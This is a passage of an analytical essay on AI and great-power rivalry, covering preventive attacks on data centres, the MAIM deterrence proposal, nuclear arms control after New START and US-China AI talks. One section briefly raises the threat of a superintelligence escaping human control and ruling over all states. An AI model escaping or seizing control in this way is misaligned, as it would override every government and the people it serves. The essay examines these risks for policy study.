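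A cheaper option is to keep an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, on domestic computers. No foreign government can withdraw a copy that has already been downloaded. However, many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a country that chooses this option to protect itself from the United States may come to rely on China for newer versions. It would also have to accept a model some months behind the best. That may be good enough for most public services, but not for defending networks against an attacker with a stronger model. Segal warns that the middle powers may never catch up if advanced AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI.

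## Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI lead? The debate of 2025–2026

Export controls are a fairly mild way to hold back a rival. A government that expected a rival to gain an overwhelming lead in AI might also consider sabotaging or bombing the rival's data centres. The fear comes from the possibility that AI will speed up AI research. Each generation of models would then help to build the next one sooner, and a lead of a few months could become impossible to close.

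In an August report for CNAS (2026), Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, urged the American government to study how it could stop China from reaching AGI first if a surprise breakthrough put China ahead. He wanted officials to examine options including stealing the technology, cyberattacks and military strikes on the data centres that train and run Chinese models. According to OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), many critics called the proposal reckless. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, but there is no public record of a state bombing data centres to slow a rival's progress in AI.

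### How quickly could power shift?

The best recent evidence of a speed-up comes from the evaluation group METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

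A doubling of pace would matter a great deal if only one country achieved it. Suppose the laggard starts seven months behind, the average Chinese delay since 2023, and keeps its old pace while the leader's doubles. A year later, the laggard would need 19 months to reach the point where the leader then stood. If both countries doubled their pace, the delay would shrink to three and a half months. METR's estimate covers one company and tasks with clear goals, so it is weak evidence that a whole country is increasing its lead.

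Better models also take time to change an economy or an army. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* about how dangerous the transition would be. James Fearon, a contributor whose 1995 article set out the bargaining model of war, points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions by people who want different things. AI could speed up some of this work, but the weapons would still have to be built and tested.

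### Which beliefs would make an attack likely?

Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply the theory of preventive war to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) lists their four variables: the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of an attack, its costs, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems.

The pressure to attack depends on how large and how fast leaders expect the shift in power to be, and how long they expect it to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the military, a state that falls behind can hope to catch up. The pressure is much stronger if leaders expect the first country with AGI to gain a large advantage within months and keep it.

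Possible targets for an attack, according to Karl Mueller of RAND, include chip factories, laboratories, power supplies, the models themselves and even researchers. An attack is more likely to work if a country's progress depends on a few enormous data centres than if its computing is spread across many sites. Even a successful attack may not delay a rival for long. At the growth rates assumed earlier for American and Chinese models, destroying nine-tenths of a country's chips would set it back by only about 11 months, or less if its factories could replace the losses quickly.

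The consequences for the attacker range from almost none, if nobody traces a cyberattack, to nuclear war. The attacker would also lose whatever it could have gained from its rival's work. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, copy what it could and then put the technology to better use. If China learns from American models by distillation, it would lose a source of knowledge by wrecking them.

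Finally, the decision to attack depends on what leaders expect a much stronger rival to do. They may fear that it will start a war, or make demands that would be little better than defeat. The worst version of this fear, which some researchers call "trampling", is that the United States would use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. Foreign governments could believe this even if experts doubted that AI could provide such an advantage. Leaders who expected a stronger rival to leave them alone would have much less reason to attack.

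The calculation below uses invented figures to illustrate how these variables interact. Suppose a government thinks subjugation by its rival would be as bad as a general war. An attack then makes sense only if it reduces the chance of subjugation by more than it raises the chance of general war.

| What leaders believe | Chance that the rival's lead ends in subjugation | Share of that risk an attack would remove | Chance that an attack starts a general war | Does attacking look worthwhile? |
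|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will change power slowly | 5% | 50% | 10% | No (removes 2.5 points of risk, adds 10) |
| The winner will gain a sudden, lasting lead | 60% | 50% | 10% | Yes (removes 30, adds 10) |
| The same, but the rival has dispersed its data centres | 60% | 10% | 10% | No (removes 6, adds 10) |
| The same, but the rival would probably retaliate heavily | 60% | 50% | 40% | No (removes 30, adds 40) |
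| The lead is less dangerous, and covert sabotage is possible | 20% | 10% | 1% | Yes (removes 2, adds 1) |

To launch an open military strike, a state would need extreme beliefs about AI and considerable confidence that the war would stay limited. Covert sabotage is more likely because it requires much less of both, even though it achieves less.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Clark quotes them as saying that the odds are highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. The researchers also think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

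A state facing a rival's monopoly has more to fear, but the state that already has AGI would know what the technology can do and might use it to make an attack succeed, which may explain that last finding. A commentary by LawAI, a legal research institute, describes how a country that could put millions of artificial experts to work on weapons might be tempted to attack before anyone else caught up. Schub similarly found that preventive conflict is most likely when one side is far stronger. However, the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the American atomic monopoly, and China, unlike the Soviet Union then, could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

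### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt formerly ran Google and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they argue that if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals will sabotage the project. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from covertly spoiling a training run to physically damaging data centres.

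The proposal also covers the risk that a rival loses control of superintelligence, which could endanger everyone. A rival that kept control could dominate everyone else, so other states would have reason to stop the project in either case. Hendrycks and colleagues combine the threat to stop such projects with measures to keep AI away from terrorists and to keep the United States competitive.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three claims, using China as the state that is behind:

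1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. China will therefore sabotage the American project, or threaten to.
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

If all three are true, the United States will not develop superintelligence alone. IAPS distinguishes this prediction from the recommendation that the two countries advance slowly together, with each able to sabotage the other. The recommendation requires more than the prediction, because its supporters would have to keep the threat of sabotage effective for years.

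RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives a reason to doubt the third claim. Its simplest model is a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, so both sabotage constantly instead of showing restraint. As in other repeated games, restraint would depend on detecting violations quickly.

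Detection is a serious difficulty for MAIM. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND analyst Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. A defender of MAIM could reply that spies may see a good deal. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, cites RAND's finding that leading AI companies are years away from reliably keeping out the most capable state hackers. The weaknesses that let a rival steal a model would also help it monitor and interfere with the project. But this argument fails if the companies improve their security, which they have other good reasons to do.

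Even a state with good intelligence would not know when to act. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so there would be no obvious moment to attack. Governments could agree on a red line in advance, such as a limit on AI doing AI research without human oversight. Brundage sees an important difference between punishing a state that has broken a well-defined safety standard and attacking one when no standard exists. Mueller warns, however, that a rival can safely go right up to a clear red line. A vague one might keep the rival further away, but it also makes it easier for each side to misjudge the other.

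Mazarr also questions whether the threat is credible. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that a state that reached superintelligence quickly enough might be able to block an attack. The first objection applies less to covert sabotage of a few important training runs. But a company can restart a spoiled run from a saved copy, and its researchers keep what they have learned. The saboteur might have to strike repeatedly to hold back a determined rival, and each strike would raise the chance of exposure.

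Threats to retaliate in kind may not prevent such attacks. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI projects if the leader lost more valuable ones. The leader would therefore have to threaten something worse than damage to its rival's AI industry. But a threat to respond so severely to a minor or deniable attack would be hard to believe, and carrying it out could start the war that both sides wanted to avoid.

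The comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading in one important respect, because mutual assured destruction depended on each side being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas MAIM depends on each side being able to strike first successfully. Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government watches the other's research and is ready to act on ambiguous signs. Hendrycks and colleagues are probably right that rivals would be tempted to sabotage a project they feared, but it is much less clear that this temptation would produce a stable peace.

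### Would AGI cancel nuclear deterrence?

The case for a preventive attack is much weaker if losing the AI race would not leave a country at its rival's mercy. Fearon argues that it would not, at least if the country has well-protected nuclear weapons. To attack without suffering retaliation, the rival would have to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden warhead that could reach its cities, or build an almost perfect defence.

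An attacker would find it hard to destroy every weapon in a hidden arsenal. If a country has 100 hidden weapons and a rival can destroy each with 99% reliability, there is a 63% chance that at least one survives, assuming the chances are independent. Raising the reliability to 99.9% cuts that chance to about 10%, but nobody could test such an operation in advance, so the attacker would not know whether the reliability figure was right. The defender could also add decoys more cheaply than the attacker could improve its search.

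Fearon thinks AI-assisted hacking would not solve this problem either. States can disconnect nuclear controls from outside networks more thoroughly and use printed codes for some messages. An attack that did disable communications would probably do so only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Better missile defences would encourage rivals to find other ways to deliver nuclear weapons, as Russia did after the United States left the ABM Treaty. A desperate state might smuggle nuclear devices into its rival's cities.

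He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side could usually beat the weaker one, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of the American population, but it can deter an invasion because its leader would probably accept a very high risk of nuclear war to survive. On this argument, even huge economic growth from AGI would not let the United States conquer China or dictate to it on vital matters.

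*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation (2026), takes a different view, noting that military planners have long considered a first strike to cripple an enemy's nuclear forces. Fearon accepts that AI could make such a strike more likely to succeed against a country that did not adapt. He expects countries to adapt, but concedes that the resulting arms race would bring its own dangers.

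His argument is strongest against the fear of outright conquest and less reassuring about smaller stakes. He allows that better targeting could help whichever state used it first to seize some kinds of territory, and gives a Chinese attack on Taiwan as an example. Such a dispute might not threaten either side's survival, so nuclear threats would be less believable and a temporary AI lead might matter. Leaders could therefore feel pressure to act early even if AGI never produced a decisive strategic advantage.

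*Against racing to AGI* makes the related point that losing the race would be much less frightening if the winner gained no such advantage. But Mueller emphasizes that leaders act on what they believe. If a government wrongly thought that its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons, it might attack a project that posed no such threat. He therefore advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate AGI's military potential. This will be difficult, because AI companies have good reason to promise investors dramatic results, and officials who want larger budgets may repeat the claims.

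Mueller does not think such beliefs would usually lead to war. Leaders rarely start a war when they know the risks are very large, although desperation can drive them to it, as it did Japan in 1941. Mazarr reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition, in which adoption matters as much as having the best model. American officials expect to stay ahead. Neither government therefore seems to hold the beliefs that would make an attack most likely, but a sudden breakthrough could change this.

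### Ambiguity or speed?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how close their rivals are to it. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks a faster and more open transition would shorten this period, and that AGI could help governments predict how a rival would interpret sanctions, a blockade or a military movement.

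Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous. He notes that AI companies used to hold some models back for many months but now often give outside testers only days or weeks. Governments in a hurry may also hand more military decisions to machines. He describes a "flash war" in which automated systems respond to one another so quickly that a conflict escalates before people understand it. The nuclear powers had years to develop hotlines and treaties, whereas a few weeks of progress in AI might upset the balance of power.

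Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because their forecasts differ. In 2025 Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so she worried about decades of uncertainty. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, the period of uncertainty will be short anyway.

Kreps and Brundage also emphasize different causes of war in the bargaining model. Kreps is concerned mainly with private information, which openness can reduce. Brundage's fear of a sudden point of no return is closer to the commitment problem. Openness may not help with that, because a rival that sees a large shift coming may have a clearer reason to attack. Kreps's proposal therefore works only if openness shows that both sides are advancing together or that the coming shift is smaller than they feared.

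Kreps acknowledges that a state that opens its programme may suffer if its rival stays secretive. She proposes published test results, tracking of compute and technical checks that reveal less than full inspections. Brundage wants similar measures, combined with common safety standards. Although they disagree about how fast AI should advance, both want governments to know more about each other's work.

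### Preparing to ride out an attack

Making data centres harder to disable could discourage attacks without threatening anyone. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter new weapons that an adversary develops with AI. Its approach draws on measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The strategy is meant to help the United States avoid disaster whichever country reaches AGI first, not to win the race or slow it down.

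Mazarr proposes a similar policy, called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence, keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare society for AI-assisted cyberattacks and epidemics. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work. A promise not to attack would be least believable when one country was about to pull far ahead, which is when both would need it most. Resilience would still help if the promise failed.

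These policies conflict directly with MAIM, under which each country's vulnerability to sabotage is supposed to reassure the other. Dispersing computing across many sites makes a preventive attack less useful, but it also protects a state that is trying to dominate. Mueller notes that a country cannot maximize both its protection and its vulnerability.

The choice between them depends partly on whether a sudden monopoly is likely. Hardening data centres removes a temptation to attack and allows little harm if progress is gradual, but it might protect the most dangerous project in the world if one project could leap far ahead. Gradual progress seems more likely, given how closely Chinese models have followed American ones, so resilience is probably the better policy for now. But it would be expensive. Companies that prefer a few huge, efficient sites have little reason to pay for extra ones,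 and the American government has limited influence over these companies.

Better security against hackers and better ways to identify attackers involve fewer trade-offs. Mueller thinks the ability to trace attacks is clearly desirable, since a state that expects to be identified is easier to deter and a victim is less likely to blame the wrong country.

### Losing control as a reason to attack, or to slow down

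*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies three dangers in racing to AGI: a country may lose the race, the race may trigger a war, and people may lose control of AI altogether. Earlier arms races did not pose the third danger. Superintelligence might let one state rule over all the others, but if the AI escaped human control, it might rule over every state, including the one that built it.

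The three dangers can make one another worse. A country that rushes to avoid losing gives others reason to worry about both its success and its mistakes. Rendall and colleagues add that a weaker state losing ground might let AI make nuclear launch decisions so that it could still retaliate after a surprise attack. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, "Dead Hand", for a similar purpose.

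Loss of control also changes the argument about preventive attack. The leader could normally try to calm a rival by showing that it had no aggressive plans, but this would not help if the rival feared the leader's AI more than the leader's government. The rival would want evidence that the system was safe, which nobody yet knows how to provide for an AI far more capable than people. But an attack could make loss of control more likely if the leader responded by hiding its work or rushing to finish it.

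Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. They want the United States to improve safety on its own and with others, and to avoid provoking a race that might not otherwise happen. A leading state that fears its own AI could escape has a selfish reason to follow this advice, even if it does not trust China. But it would first have to believe the risk is serious, and a government that expects AGI to bring a decisive advantage may be reluctant to conclude that the technology is too dangerous to use.

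### What a rival can see

Debs and Monteiro's model implies that a state is less likely to attack by mistake if it can see what its rival is building. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) considers it feasible to verify the development of nuclear weapons but not of AGI, because AGI work takes place inside commercial clouds. This overstates the difference, since American intelligence badly misjudged the Soviet atomic bomb project in the 1940s, and anyone with satellite photographs can now estimate how much computing a large data centre contains.

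| Part of an AI project | What a rival can observe | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Buildings, cooling equipment and power use | Who is using the chips, and for what |
| Chips | The output of a few large factories | Smuggled chips, and who really controls those that companies rent out |
| Research methods | Published papers | Improvements that a company keeps secret |
| Models | Public releases and test results | Stronger models in use inside the company |

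The physical build-up is therefore like a visible investment. A country could hardly build the world's largest data centre unnoticed, so a rival would have time to respond by negotiating or building more itself. But the most feared shift would come from AI improving AI. That could happen on chips a company already had, in buildings that looked the same from above, so it would be much more like a hidden weapons programme.

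METR's work at Anthropic shows how hard it is to make this part visible. Anthropic let METR see internal data but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. This is another transparency-security trade-off, because the details that would best show a rival how quickly a company was advancing could also help the rival catch up.

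Between nuclear powers, the likely losses from an open strike should deter it even when the evidence of a dangerous project is good. Covert sabotage seems to carry little risk, so a government might try it on little more than suspicion, as in the cases in Debs and Monteiro's model where war is less damaging and most attacks without proof are mistaken. The victim could also make mistakes because, as Fearon notes of military networks, it can be hard to tell whether an adversary or a fault caused a failure. A company whose training run collapsed might face the same problem, and its government could retaliate for an attack that never happened.

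## Negotiations on nuclear arms, military AI and superintelligence, 2018–2026

Warning channels and agreed limits could make such mistakes less likely. Between 2018 and 2026, however, the major nuclear powers abandoned more limits than they adopted. They also began to discuss AI but put very little in writing.

### The end of the INF Treaty

In October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, the 1987 ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles, and the treaty ended in August 2019. Since 2014 the United States had publicly accused Russia of violating it with a new cruise missile. Russia denied this and replied that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. The treaty's inspections had stopped in 2001, as its terms provided, so neither side could use them to settle the dispute.

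In *No Losers*, Perkovich accepts that Russia cheated and suggests this was because a state may want to cheat on a treaty, or withdraw from it, if the military balance shifts against it after signing. In 2007 Putin had complained that countries such as Iran and North Korea were acquiring missiles that Russia could not have.

The United States also objected to China's missiles. An American admiral told Congress in 2017 that about 95% of China's land-based missiles would violate the treaty if China were a party to it, and Trump mentioned China's missiles when he announced the withdrawal. The United States had stayed in the treaty for more than four years after accusing Russia of violating it, so the Russian violation alone does not explain the timing of the withdrawal.

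Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. In 2024 American forces took a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines. Russia has used a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, to strike Ukraine with conventional warheads and is building a base for it in Belarus, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) by SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks the world's arsenals.

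### China's growing arsenal

China had about 290 nuclear warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) estimates that it now has about 620, while *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at about 600, with more in production. Since 2020 China has built about 320 silos for intercontinental missiles. The US Defense Department expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To get there, China would have to add up to 95 a year, about twice its average since 2019.

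China would still have far fewer warheads than the United States and Russia, which have roughly 4,000 usable ones each. The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) gives totals of more than 5,000 each, which include retired weapons. If it added 95 a year, China would not reach 4,000 until about 2061. But SIPRI thinks it could have at least as many intercontinental missiles as either rival by about 2030.

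Some American officials think China wants parity, or a force it could use to coerce its neighbours. Zhang, who draws on Chinese-language sources, argues that China has always sized its force against whichever country its leaders considered the main enemy. In the 1980s they stopped building once they could retaliate against Soviet cities. After 2011 they came to see the United States as the main enemy and feared that American strikes and missile defences could together prevent China from retaliating. If Zhang is right, the size of China's future force depends heavily on what the United States builds.

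The new silos fit either explanation, because a country might build them to survive a first strike or to threaten its neighbours. American restraint on missile defence would be a better test, because China should then slow its build-up if Zhang is right. The Trump administration is instead planning Golden Dome, a missile-defence system estimated to cost $1.2 trillion.

China has consistently refused to join the United States and Russia in three-way limits on nuclear arms. In 2020 the first Trump administration invited it to join American and Russian negotiators in Vienna. A senior Chinese official replied that China would gladly take part if the United States cut its nuclear arsenal to China's level. In February 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman said it was "neither fair nor reasonable" to ask China to join at this stage, according to The Pulse of NH's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires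 as Trump looks to include China*.

The Soviet Union similarly rejected an American freeze in 1964 and accepted one in 1972, after it had caught up in missiles. But China would have a reason to refuse even if it did not want parity. If inspectors learned where its 620 warheads were, that information could be used to target them, and losing some hiding places would weaken a small force more than a large one.

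### The expiry of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 missiles and bombers, according to DW. Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, but these stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine.

In September 2025 Putin proposed that both sides informally keep to the limits for a year after the treaty expired. Trump said this sounded "like a good idea", according to NTI, but the United States never formally answered. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the world's two largest arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in more than half a century, according to PBS News' *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty* (2026). Russia said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States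 did.

American objections to extending New START concerned both Russia and China. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the State Department official Thomas DiNanno called Russia's larger stock of short-range nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not cover, an "intolerable disadvantage" and also wanted to address China's growth. He said an extension would not have benefited the United States or the world (Cook, 2026, *The nuclear time bomb ticking beneath Putin, Xi and Trump*). According to an analyst in TRT World's *As New START treaty expires*, the worry was that the limits would have held the United States level with Russia and, increasingly, with China.

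The growth of China's nuclear arsenal is a good argument against another long treaty between only two states, but a poor one against Putin's offer, because China could hardly have added more than about 100 warheads in a year. Russia, by contrast, could quickly load extra warheads onto its missiles, as Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned the Senate.

### Why equal ceilings fail with three states

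Two rivals can agree on the same warhead ceiling. Suppose instead that the United States, Russia and China negotiate ceilings of a, r and c. If the United States insists on matching both rivals combined, a must be at least r + c. If Russia insists on equality with the United States, r must be at least a. Both demands can be met only if China is allowed no warheads (c = 0).

The table shows some possible deals, based on the assumption that China deploys 1,000 warheads by 2030. That is probably too many, since China keeps most of its warheads in storage.

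| Deal | United States | Russia | China | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old limits, with China left out | 1,550 | 1,550 | 1,000 | The United States faces 2,550 |
| Equal ceilings | 1,550 | 1,550 | 1,550 | The United States could face 3,100 |
| The United States matches both rivals | 2,550 | 1,550 | 1,000 | Russia loses equality |
| Everyone at China's 2026 level | 620 | 620 | 620 | The United States and Russia give up most of their forces and could each face 1,240 |

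A few hundred surviving American warheads could still deter both Russia and China. The size of the arsenal matters more because the United States also wants to be able to destroy enemy weapons before they are launched. Assigning two warheads to each of China's 320 new silos would take 640 warheads, or 41% of the old American limit. But Zhang thinks the American ability to carry out such strikes is driving China's buildup.

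Russia has further objections. In *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (Averre, 2026), the retired Russian general Evgeny Buzhinsky says that arms control should be between equals, and that adding China would mean adding Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Russia aims to deter the United States, Britain and France, while China aims to deter the United States and India.

The Washington Naval Treaty limited five navies. But the United States did not insist on a fleet as large as those of Britain and Japan combined, largely because it no longer expected to fight Britain. American planners now worry that Russia and China might act together, so they are less willing to disregard either country's arsenal.

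On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen for 80 minutes. Their joint declaration repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. It set no timetable and announced no arms-control negotiations, and Putin said it had no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the three countries, with Britain and France, had said more about disarmament in 2022, and that the five have held nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results.

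Still, Gottemoeller had suggested before the meeting that even a vague framework would be progress, because China had been so unwilling to discuss nuclear limits. Weisiger (2024) explains in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that a government may also avoid asking for talks because its rivals could then demand concessions elsewhere. He adds that nothing since the Cold War has frightened leaders the way the Cuban missile crisis did.

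### What the AI talks put in writing

The AI talks have produced even less in writing. The table separates published commitments, claims by one side, and the leaders' public positions.

| Meeting | What governments published | What one side reported | What each side said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A declaration by 28 countries and the EU on the risks of advanced AI | | The United States and China both signed |
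| Geneva, May 2024 | No joint text | | The United States complained of Chinese misuse of AI, and China of American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Each government's summary said that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | | Both also called for prudence in military AI |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No AI agreement | Chip controls did not come up (US trade representative) | |
| Washington, September 2026 | A plan for a channel to handle AI incidents | An agreement to use the term "super intelligence" (White House) | Trump wanted to leave AI as it was, and Xi wanted human control |
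| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No written commitment on military AI | People must take part in military decisions made with AI (US treasury secretary) | Trump warned against regulation, and Xi again called for human control |

The Bletchley declaration acknowledged that the most advanced AI could cause "catastrophic" harm, whether by accident or on purpose. Its signatories promised to cooperate on research but accepted no limits. The statements by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in Lima were more specific, affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They required little of either government, since neither had announced any plan to hand that decision to AI or offered the other a way to verify compliance.

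In September 2026 China's commerce ministry announced the first AI dialogue between China and the United States, although officials from the two countries had already met in Geneva two years earlier. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments then announced a channel for these notifications and promised faster work on military crisis communications.

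Trump's public position was much less cooperative. That week he told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He also wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later Xi stood beside him and called for AI to remain "always under human control". The two leaders expressed the same contrasting positions again in Shenzhen, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

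The American account of an agreement in Shenzhen on military AI is based on a television interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying both that people should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. A drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle by itself would violate the first version but probably not the second, which is narrower. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reports that the claim appeared in no written statement after the talks. The 2024 commitment covers only nuclear weapons, but both governments published it, so it is better evidence of what they accept.

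An incident channel needs no inspectors and could help if one state mistook an accident for sabotage. A government would still have to decide to use it, and a company that had lost control of a model might not tell its own government in time.

### Autonomous weapons and the middle powers

Many more states take part in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Their main forum, a 1980 convention on conventional weapons, works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed in Geneva to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft them, but governments did not decide whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without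 committing to a treaty* (November 2026).

China's position is more ambiguous. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them as weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop after launch. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would not affect most military AI.

Middle powers have pushed much harder than the major powers for rules on autonomous weapons. Austria led General Assembly resolutions on these weapons, and more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states called for a binding treaty in 2023. The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of conferences on military AI. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a nonbinding plan at the Seoul conference in 2024, but China did not.

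Some countries care at least as much about access to AI as about its risks. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this statement as criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones. Such countries might support a ban on certain weapons but oppose limits on who can build advanced models.

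### Why AI is hard to verify

Any agreement stronger than a hotline raises the problem of checking compliance. Vaynman and Volpe argue that two features of a technology largely determine how hard this is. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how developers make it, where users deploy it and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they also learn more about things the agreement does not cover when the technology is highly integrated.

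| | Used for a few narrow purposes | Used throughout the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles: many ways to check | Warships and aircraft: less need for intrusive inspection |
| Military use is hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: intensive inspection, but few other secrets at risk | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: the "dead zone" |

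In the dead zone, inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would expose too much sensitive information. In a study of 24 military technologies, states had failed to reach arms control agreements on almost all those in this zone. For example, a net that removes debris from orbit could also capture an enemy satellite. The pattern supports the theory, but 24 cases are few, and researchers who know that an agreement exists might unconsciously classify the technology it covers as easier to check.

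In their chapter of the report by Kreps and colleagues, the two political scientists place AI in the dead zone because the same model can plan deliveries or military supplies, and a user may be able to convert it from one use to the other in hours. They reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency because inspecting a nuclear power plant reveals little about a country's other forces, whereas inspecting an AI model might reveal its algorithms, its training data and how the armed forces use it.

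This argument is strongest for rules about how people use AI. An inspector could watch an operator approve every attack, and a software update could remove the operator the next day. The argument is weaker for the largest training runs, which need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. A limit on those runs would be easier to monitor than a promise to keep people in control of weapons, but it would constrain companies much more.

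### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe therefore want leading states to keep military AI easy to recognize instead of controlling AI as a whole. They propose a "cartel" of the main AI powers and companies. Its members would require military systems to carry hidden digital marks, run on special hardware or stay on separate networks. They might also require these systems to explain their decisions in ways people could check. Members would audit one another and supply advanced military AI only to countries that accepted the same standards.

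They point to rockets as a precedent. In the early 1960s, space rockets and nuclear missiles looked much alike on their launch pads. The superpowers then put missiles in underground silos to protect them, while civilian rockets stayed above ground. This made missiles much easier to count, although nobody did it to help arms control.

Companies might join to win government contracts, keep access to important markets or get help paying for compliance. The paper argues that too many countries and companies develop AI for one or two dominant states to run such a system. It describes the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, as a useful model.

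A digital mark can show that a system is military, but an unmarked system might also be military if its owner is cheating. The military reasons that separated missiles from space rockets may not apply to AI, since armed forces now buy commercial models because they are useful for many tasks. The cartel would work best where the leading states already had similar capabilities and trusted each other's audits. Excluded countries would probably make the same complaint as Pakistan. To win them over, the cartel might have to share useful civilian models, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered help with nuclear power.

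### Guarantees built into chips

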